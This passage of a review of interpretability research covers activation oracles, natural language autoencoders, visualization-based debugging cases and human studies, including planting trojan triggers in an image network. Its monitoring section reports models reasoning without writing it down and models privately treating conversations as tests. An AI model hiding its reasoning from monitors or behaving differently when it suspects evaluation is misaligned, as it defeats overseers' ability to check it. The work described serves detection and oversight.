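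Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model for this job. The user supplies one or more activations and asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether the text is positive about a film. After the copy's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the residual stream h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

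For example, if h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), the method adds (6, 8). This lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes, including differences between two models' activations.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model was following. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations, which requires no labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

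The main tests asked for information that the oracle could not have copied from the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, they taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle only the activations for a sentence containing a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of the open models was right about 5% of the time.

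These scores show that the oracle extracts real information, since its training included no activations from fine-tuned models. Still, most of its answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses incorrectly and was not trained to express uncertainty, so its wording doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

### How much of an oracle's answer comes from the activations?

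In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles on a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. Of the oracles' answers to 77 questions about problems in mathematics, physics and logic, 49.4% were vague or generic. When asked for the result of an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept outputting "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was −8,369.

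An oracle can also produce a good answer without using any information about the hidden computation. Much of its training consists of recovering nearby tokens, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that, a problem known as text inversion. For example, if the preceding sentence mentions modular arithmetic, an answer that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic gives the user little new information.

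To control for this, Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems in which one version lacked some necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They found 54 passages with identical wording in the model's reasoning about both versions. The activations behind the same words should differ, because the model had all the necessary facts in only one version. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. When nothing was missing, its output indicated that information was missing 59% of the time.

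In a larger test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Only about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. After Jakkli and colleagues removed the cases that another language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% were left. A model given only the few tokens that the activations came from got none of 181 cases right, so the oracle did recover information from elsewhere in the text, but it wasn't clear that it recovered anything that wasn't in the text.

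An experiment that pushed the model's activations slightly towards "pirate" gives better evidence that the oracle detects a real signal. At low strength, the push hardly changed the output, and a language model that read the output did not detect the change, but the oracle detected it from the activations.

Another difficulty is that an oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may be able to answer without using the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked about political topics that Chinese models avoid, to see if the oracle could recover what the model was withholding. The oracle gave revealing answers, but on some topics it gave them even more readily without activations, apparently because its training had made it less likely to refuse. Asking the same question without activations is therefore a necessary control.

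Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to the training questions, many of which probably can't be answered from the activations. An oracle trained on such questions learns to guess. They replaced these with questions about what the model would later write in its own reasoning, chosen so that the text so far wouldn't reveal the answer. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

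They also dispute some of the negative results. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which lowers their accuracy to chance even if they score "Yes" higher when it is correct. In one test for sycophancy, meaning answers adjusted to please the user, accuracy was 50%, but the oracle scored a random sycophantic case above a random ordinary one 83% of the time. The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the negative results, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of ranking measure in their own sycophancy test and found only 60%.

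The improved oracles still often invent content. Asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers that agree partly remedies this. In the secret-word test, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases still had an answer. For 1,000 cases, that means about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 and 534. Someone debugging a model would often accept that trade, since a false lead can waste more time than no lead. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, since an oracle that answered "10" to every sum would pass this filter.

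### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

The training of an oracle requires questions with known answers, and a user has to know what to ask. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid both requirements. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z of a few short paragraphs, from which the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover h. Training minimizes the average of

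‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a better reconstruction. It can't learn by ordinary backpropagation because its output is discrete tokens.

Copies of the original model produced nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of it. The verbalizer's descriptions thus start out as one model's guesses about another, based only on the text. After this training, the reconstructions captured about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80%.

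A reconstruction can be good even if the words don't mean what they seem to. The two models could, for example, have learned to encode information in the word order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

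The researchers also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed this to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at the line break. When the added change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

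The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a push in a random direction did. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

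Descriptions are harder to verify when they concern something nobody can check directly, such as whether a model treats a conversation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as positive if any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations were positive, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned in its written output that it might be in a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were positive, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate of positives. This rate depends on how many tokens are sampled, so it is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't measure how strongly the model represents a conversation as a test.

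### False details

Natural language autoencoders also produce descriptions that contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions against the original text, and found false claims at a substantial rate that barely changed during training. The descriptions usually capture the general theme but often get details wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a well-known chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

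The training objective helps explain why this persists. Given the name of a Korean chronicle, the reconstructor can rebuild the part of the activation that represents Korean history, whether or not the chronicle appeared. Deleting claims one at a time supports this explanation. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, false but related claims less, and unrelated claims least. The differences were too noisy to show which individual claims are true.

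Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method, such as an attribution graph. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text. The error rate is unknown for claims about the model's hidden reasoning, which a person debugging the model most wants to rely on.

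An oracle's fabrications may be harder to spot, because the question suggests an answer. If a user asks whether the model took the author for a Russian speaker, the oracle can base a plausible reply on the word "Russian". An autoencoder's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. But either kind of model could make inferences that go beyond the activation, whereas the logit lens only applies a fixed calculation.

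The computation required also limits how the method can be used. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### From research tool to monitor

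Developers have so far monitored their models largely by reading what the models write, including their written reasoning. This works less well if a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

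This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities over the year to December 2026. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while translating activations into text is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its production models on such tools, but Lindsey adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

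## What faults have been found this way?

Researchers have found real faults by looking inside networks, but have seldom repaired the network and measured the effect. Six cases published between 2013 and 2025 show what the approach can do. In each, it also matters whether an ordinary metric, such as accuracy on photographs not used in training, would have revealed the fault with less effort.

### A first layer that skipped too many pixels

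Zeiler and Fergus set out to improve AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Their copy came within 0.1 percentage points of the published error rate, so there was no obvious sign of a fault.

To see past the first layer, they used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which traces a single activation back to the pixels behind it. The user runs a photograph through the network, picks one activation and sets all the others in its layer to zero. The deconvnet then works back towards the image, repeating three steps:

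1. Unpool. AlexNet's pooling steps keep only the largest activation in each small region. The deconvnet records where that activation was. If a region held 1, 5, 2 and 0, the value coming back goes to the second position and the others get zero.
2. Rectify. Negative values become zero, because the network's own activations at these layers are never negative.
3. Filter. The layer's filters run in reverse, so each value spreads back over the inputs that produced it, in proportion to their weights. A unit with weights of 2 and −1 sends a value of 3 back as 6 and −3, and the next rectifying step removes the −3.

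The result looks like a fragment of the photograph that emphasizes the parts that drove the activation. Backpropagation differs only in the second step, where it blocks the units that were inactive for this photograph instead of negative values. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus covered the part of a photograph that appeared in a channel's picture, and the channel's activity dropped sharply.

The pictures of AlexNet showed two problems. The first-layer filters detected mostly very coarse or very fine patterns, and some looked "dead". The second layer showed aliasing, which happens when a network samples a fine pattern too coarsely. AlexNet's first-layer filters were 11 × 11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. At this stride, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels give readings that repeat only every 20 pixels, just as much broader stripes would. A stride of 2 avoids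 this because it takes more than two readings, on average, in every 5 pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new pictures showed no visible aliasing and fewer dead filters. The share of validation photographs whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Pictures made during training also showed a few first-layer filters dominating the rest, so Zeiler and Fergus capped the magnitude of every filter's weights.

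It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from fixing the faults they saw. Their network also had a stride of 2 in the second layer, and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet's were split between two processors. They did not test these changes separately. Widening layers 3 to 5, which no picture had suggested, lowered the error further, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

An engineer who tried different filter sizes and strides could therefore have found the same improvement from the error rate alone. But the error rate doesn't show where to start, and many changes don't lower it. For example, doubling the size of the last two hidden layers of the AlexNet copy left its error at 18.1%.

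### Dumbbells with arms and whales with baseballs

The aliasing came from the network's design, but other faults come from the training photographs. Measuring accuracy can easily fail to reveal these faults if the test photographs come from the same source.

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used activation maximization to make images for the output classes of a Google classifier. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a weightlifter's muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

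The dumbbell example is one of the best-known faults found by visualization, but the evidence for it is thin. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report measuring or repairing the fault. The images suggest that arms raise the score for "dumbbell", but a dumbbell on its own may raise it enough. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on a gym floor would have settled the question. Someone could also have noticed the arms by looking through the training photographs, although with 1,000 classes they would have needed a reason to look at that one.

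Adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale made the network classify it as a great white shark. This fault is a better example because it was predicted before it was observed. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares two classes by plotting activations according to which class they contribute to more. On the "great white shark" side of the comparison with "grey whale", one picture resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, and in the layer mixed5b it contributed most to "baseball" and other kinds of ball.

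If that was right, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale did change the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Another comparison suggested that InceptionV1 recognizes a scuba diver's air tank partly with its detectors for steam locomotives.

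The article then tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the predicted class in about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 at the most effective size and in the best corner. The article also tested patches of random noise, to check whether the original patches worked merely by covering part of the animal or object in the photograph.

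Measuring accuracy on ordinary photographs would not reveal this fault, since hardly any photographs of whales contain baseballs. Pasting an object from every class into photographs of every other class would reveal it, but there are almost a million combinations, and the atlas helped researchers choose which ones to try.

This is still an inefficient way to find such faults. The article acknowledges that a different method would probably find them more systematically, and that patches optimized to fool a network work far more reliably. Many comparisons between classes revealed nothing similar, and the tests covered only InceptionV1. The article doesn't report any attempt to separate the stitching from the teeth, so we don't know whether the diagnosis would help repair the network.

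### The mistakes of a game-playing agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues tested a diagnosis by editing the network. They studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent's network receives one 64 × 64 image at a time. It outputs probabilities for the next action and a value, which is roughly the estimated chance of finishing the level.

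Activation maximization produced only "featureless clouds of color", and none of the usual remedies helped. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network recognizes objects from small arrangements of pixels, a method that works in the game but gives unpredictable results on other images. They turned to dataset examples instead. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the value. They then combined the channels into a few groups by non-negative matrix factorization and named each group from the game images that activated it most.

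The agent failed on fewer than 1% of levels. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account, and the agent drifted into it. The failure was already visible in the score, and someone watching a replay might well have guessed the cause.

The hidden layer revealed more about errors that never affected the score. Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action's result differed most from the predicted value. In one, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw detector responded to the agent's own crouching figure.

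To test whether these detectors did what their names suggested, Hilton and colleagues removed them one at a time. If v is the direction for a feature and h the activations at one position, the edit gives the next layer

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) · v

For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the part of h along v is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). In this network v was nearly a single channel, so the edit effectively disconnected that channel from the next layer. Each agent then played 10,000 levels.

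| Agent | Failures at buzzsaws | At enemies moving left | At enemies moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The effects were large and specific, which is strong evidence that the detectors carry the information their names suggest. But when Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed at them on 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did. The network must therefore have another way of detecting buzzsaws, which their pictures had not shown. The edits only made the agent worse, and whether edits like these can repair an agent remained an open question.

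Completion rates on new levels showed another fault more directly than visualization did. An agent trained on only 100 levels had a value function that rose smoothly as it played, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects, which suggested that it had memorized how long each level took. Such agents finished over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones.

The agents that generalized badly were also harder to interpret. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they found 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and for one network, one researcher found 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Still, the results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' suspicion that networks that generalize poorly are harder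 to translate into programs.

The article doesn't mention a more serious problem with agents trained on CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level. When other researchers later moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. Hilton and colleagues had noticed that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, so the network could use either to raise the value, but researchers had to change the game to find out which one the agents were following.

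### Background patches used as storage

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2 was worse than its predecessor, DINO, at object discovery, despite being better at many other tasks. In object discovery, a program called LOST uses a network's features to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. On a standard set of photographs, LOST found the object 35.3% of the time with DINOv2's features and 61.9% with DINO's.

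Darcet and colleagues mapped the length of each image patch's activation vector and found a few bright spots. Most lengths were below 100, but about 2% were above 150, typically for patches in plain areas of background. These longer vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, only in the larger versions of the network, and only after a third of the training.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patches to find out what the bright patches contained. The bright patches held less information about their own part of the photograph than ordinary patches did, but more about the photograph as a whole. A classifier could identify a patch's position 22.8% of the time from a bright patch, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary one. For photographs of aircraft, a classifier could identify the aircraft model 79.1% of the time from a bright patch, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary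 one.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was using redundant patches as storage. They retrained it with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and give the network another place to store information. The bright patches disappeared. The comparison was well controlled because they trained the same networks with and without registers.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) then found the units responsible. In a version of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, the bright patches first appeared after the feed-forward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten units were consistently very active. Jiang and colleagues copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its other activations to zero. The bright spot moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange several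 spots in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random units had little effect.

They then added one blank token and moved the bright spots to it, without retraining the model. The table compares both repairs. DeiT-III is a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs.

| Network and repair | Objects found, before | After | ImageNet accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, retrained with registers | 35.3% | 55.4% | 84.3% | 84.8% |
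| DeiT-III, retrained with registers | 11.7% | 27.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| OpenCLIP, retrained with registers | 38.8% | 37.1% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2, blank token added later | 32.2% | 53.8% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| OpenCLIP, blank token added later | 30.8% | 30.9% | 77.4% | 77.5% |

This fault hardly affects ImageNet accuracy, so measuring accuracy would never have revealed it. The object discovery score revealed the fault, but without the map nobody would have known what to change. The two OpenCLIP rows show that a cleaner map doesn't always improve performance. Darcet and colleagues found that the OpenCLIP values that LOST uses were already free of the bright spots.

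Although the bright patches were a defect, OpenCLIP also depended on the units that produced them. When Jiang and colleagues switched these units off instead of moving their activity, the network's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. Treating every odd-looking activation as an error would therefore have damaged the network. Pictures of these units would have been little help, because their role isn't tied to any particular image feature.

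Plotting where the bright patches occurred exposed another fault in DINOv2. The patches formed vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to a training step that shrank a 16 × 16 grid of position information to 7 × 7 without smoothing it first. This caused aliasing, which had also affected AlexNet ten years earlier. Adding the smoothing removed the stripes.

Most of the diagnosis has held up. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the bright patches in the largest DINOv2 lose local information and hold global information. But they also found such patches in some small networks, so size alone doesn't explain them. In one DINOv2 network, some patches stood out on a map of attention, which shows how strongly the network draws on each patch, but not on the map of lengths. Baxevanakis and colleagues add that nobody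 knows why training produces the bright patches, so registers fix a problem that isn't fully understood.

### Patches that grew too alike

Registers did not solve every problem with these feature maps. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with registers, about six times the size of DINOv2, for a million steps. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its performance at segmentation (labelling every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to) began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level.

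To see why, Siméoni and colleagues picked one patch of a photograph and coloured every other patch by how similar its features were. At 200,000 steps, the map was smooth and similar patches were close together. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches also looked similar. The patches' features were becoming more like those of the class token, an extra token that summarizes the whole image, and so less specific to their own location. This was a different fault from the one that registers fix, because the features' lengths were stable.

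The remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a training term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier, healthier copy of the network:

L = ‖X_S · X_Sᵀ − X_G · X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S has a row for each patch, containing its current features scaled to length 1, and X_G has the same for the earlier copy. Each entry in the two products is the similarity of two patches. Suppose two patches had the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier copy, so their similarity was 0. If their features are now (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the similarity is still 0 and there is no penalty. If their features are now (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6. This entry appears twice in the product, so the penalty is 2 · 0.36 = 0.72. The features can change without penalty as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

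Siméoni and colleagues added this term only after a million steps, and segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000. On one test, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier copy processed the images at double resolution. ImageNet accuracy was almost the same with the term (88.0%) as without it (88.2%). Using a reference copy from the millionth step, when the similarities had already deteriorated, gave worse results, which supports the diagnosis.

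The maps also became cleaner, but that alone is weak evidence because the new term directly rewards clean maps. The segmentation score is a better test, and it was also the first sign of the fault. A team that watched only ImageNet accuracy would have thought training was going well. The maps added an explanation of the fault specific enough to turn into a formula.

Other developers have adopted the remedy, including those of *HERO* (2026), a network for tissue images in cancer research, which uses Gram anchoring in a final stage of training. But Gram anchoring doesn't protect all local information equally. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the standard version with one that took its reference from the original DINO. In a medium-sized network, the DINO reference made it easier to match the same point across views but had mixed effects on how well the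 features preserved appearance. In a larger network, it helped preserve appearance in the deep layers but did not consistently help with matching.

### What the cases share

In half of these cases, researchers first noticed the fault in a measurement, and a picture then helped explain it. The measurements were the agent's failed levels and badly predicted moments, DINOv2's object discovery score, and DINOv3's segmentation score. Programmers also usually turn to a debugger after a program has failed. The atlas shows that pictures can also reveal a fault that no existing test covers, but confirming it requires a new test.

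The repairs with measured results came from fairly simple pictures, such as displayed filters, deconvnet projections, and maps of lengths and similarities, and none needed activation maximization. Optimized images revealed the dumbbells' arms and the baseball stitching, but nobody reported repairing either fault, and the method failed completely on the game-playing agent. Six cases are too few to show that simple pictures are better for debugging. The researchers' goals may also matter, since DINOv2's registers and DINOv3 came from teams that needed a working network, while the atlas article mainly presented a new way to visualize one.

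These are also only the published cases, and engineers who look at hidden layers and find nothing rarely write a paper about it. Zeiler and Fergus don't say whether their pictures suggested other changes that failed, and Hilton and colleagues describe their examples of failures as cherry-picked. Six successes could come from ten attempts or from a thousand, and the method would be far more useful in the first case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published a success rate for their attribution graphs, but few others do. Researchers can measure the rate properly by planting faults, because they then know in advance what there is to find.

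## How well do visualizations work in controlled tests?

A controlled test needs a question with a known answer. The answer can be a fault researchers planted in a network, or the activation of a unit, which a computer can measure for any photograph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a score for each case. Both scores are people's success rate with an explanation minus their success rate without one. Debugging utility measures success at fixing an error, and explanation utility measures success at predicting a model's behaviour.

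### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first test of this for hidden units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested channels of InceptionV1, using images made with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*.

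In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. The photographs appeared next to reference images for the same channel, nine with high activations and nine with low ones. The reference images were either optimized images or other photographs from the dataset.

Without reference images, the ten participants did little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, they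 were right about 65% of the time with an optimized image and about 73% with a photograph.

The dataset photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is a fair reply for a network that will process ordinary photographs, but it is less convincing for an engineer looking for inputs outside the dataset, such as a whale with a baseball.

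A more serious problem is that participants could pass the test without knowing what causes the activation. If the reference photographs all show dogs on grass, a participant who chooses the dog on grass will be right whether the channel detects dogs or grass.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* removed this shortcut by showing participants two copies of the same photograph, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. In one copy, the square was placed to reduce the channel's activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. If optimized images isolate the cause of an activation, they should have an advantage in this task.

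Optimized images helped about as much as the other kinds of reference images. The main analysis covers 250 crowd workers, 50 in each of five conditions. Workers were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with optimized ones. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with dataset photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important part. The margins of error are 3 to 5 percentage points, so optimized images could still be slightly better or worse than the others. A worker who ignored the reference images and always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time.

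Better images may help more. Fel and colleagues ran a similar test of MACO, their method that fixes the strength of the waves that make up an image, on output classes of three networks. Among the 174 participants whose answers they analysed, those who saw images from the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better than those who saw none. The two versions of MACO multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2 and 2.5, which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 75% or 79%.

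This is good evidence that MACO's images give people information that the older ones don't, but the test did not include dataset photographs, so we don't know whether MACO's images would have done better than those. The test also covered only output classes. A participant who recognizes a peacock in the image can look for a peacock, but hidden units often don't correspond to anything with a familiar name.

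The results also depend on where the squares go. In a pilot study, Fel and colleagues placed them as in the 2021 test. People without reference images were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. In the main study, they moved that square to another object or another part of the same object.

### Are larger and newer networks easier to interpret?

A larger network has more units, so it may use one unit for several features less often, which could make its units easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the task with two photographs for 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Crowd workers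 gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder, though most differences between networks weren't significant. Optimized images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both, even one trained to resist adversarial examples. That network's optimized images did work much better than those of the ordinary version.

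The most worrying result for debugging is that people did much worse when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder. The first version used the two photographs that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers then chose slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimized images.

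Most activations in a trace are not extreme. If channel 11 is moderately active and its pictures show floppy ears, an engineer who concludes that the network has detected a floppy ear is relying on the pictures in a range where people's predictions were poor. The unit may respond to other things at moderate strength. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, but a smooth distribution can contain several kinds of image.

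### Pruning the network for one photograph

Pictures can also be hard to use because they merge several things a unit responds to. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by removing most of the network's weights before making the picture, keeping those that matter for one chosen photograph.

SPADE runs the photograph and slightly altered copies of it through the network, and records the inputs X and outputs Y of each layer. For a layer with weights W, it then looks for new weights V, most of them zero, that minimize

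‖V · X − Y‖²

Suppose the output unit for "lighter" computes 2·flame + 2·case, where "case" means a metal case, and the photograph has flame = 1 and case = 0. The output is 2 with or without the second weight, so SPADE can remove it. Activation maximization on the pruned network will then draw flames but no case. In a real example, a network labelled photographs of a matchstick and a spotlight as "lighter". The picture made from the unpruned network didn't help explain these labels. After pruning, the picture showed a match head for the first photograph and flames for the second.

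To test whether this helps people, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues took 100 photographs that a ResNet50 had misclassified. In each, they marked one region that mattered for the correct class and another that mattered for the predicted class. Volunteers saw the photograph, both regions and a visualization of one class's output unit, but not the class's name. They had to choose the region that activated the unit or say that they couldn't tell. The 24 volunteers gave 746 ratings.

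| Answer | Ordinary picture | Picture after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Right region | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Wrong region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Couldn't tell | 22.9% | 12.6% |

The test took its correct answers from Score-CAM, an attribution method, applied to the unpruned network. It therefore measures whether the picture leads people to the same region as Score-CAM, which is useful only if Score-CAM is right. The pruned picture also applies to only one photograph, so it loses the main advantage of visualization over attribution. That is a reasonable trade-off for an engineer investigating a single misclassified photograph.

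### Finding a planted trigger

A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes a network give a particular wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet50, four of each of three types. They did this by training the network further on photographs, a few of which had a trigger and the wrong label. For each trigger that was a pasted patch, they altered about 1 photograph in 3,000.

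| Type of trigger | Example | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and an accuracy score wouldn't reveal what the triggers are.

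Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on photographs that already contained a patch. They measured how well each tool's map matched the patch's true position, and compared the maps with an edge detector's output. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector, though a few other tools were modestly better on average. This agrees with earlier studies by Adebayo and colleagues, in which attribution often failed to reveal planted faults.

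The maps do partly locate the patch. In a test of SPADE with similar triggers, ten attribution methods ranked a pixel inside the trigger above one outside it about 91% of the time on average, and 97% after pruning. But these tests use photographs that already contain the trigger, and finding such a photograph is a large part of an engineer's task.

Feature synthesis tools make images from scratch. Casper and colleagues tested nine of them. Some use activation maximization, and others make or select adversarial patches, which are small images that change the network's label when pasted into a photograph. For each tool, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools.

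People using the best single tool got the right answer 49% of the time, and the adversarial methods were among the best tools. Activation maximization of the output class also did fairly well when a small network drew the image, but the Fourier version from the 2017 recipe showed no convincing sign of success. Using all the tools together gave the best results, though not by a significant margin. No tool helped people find the style triggers.

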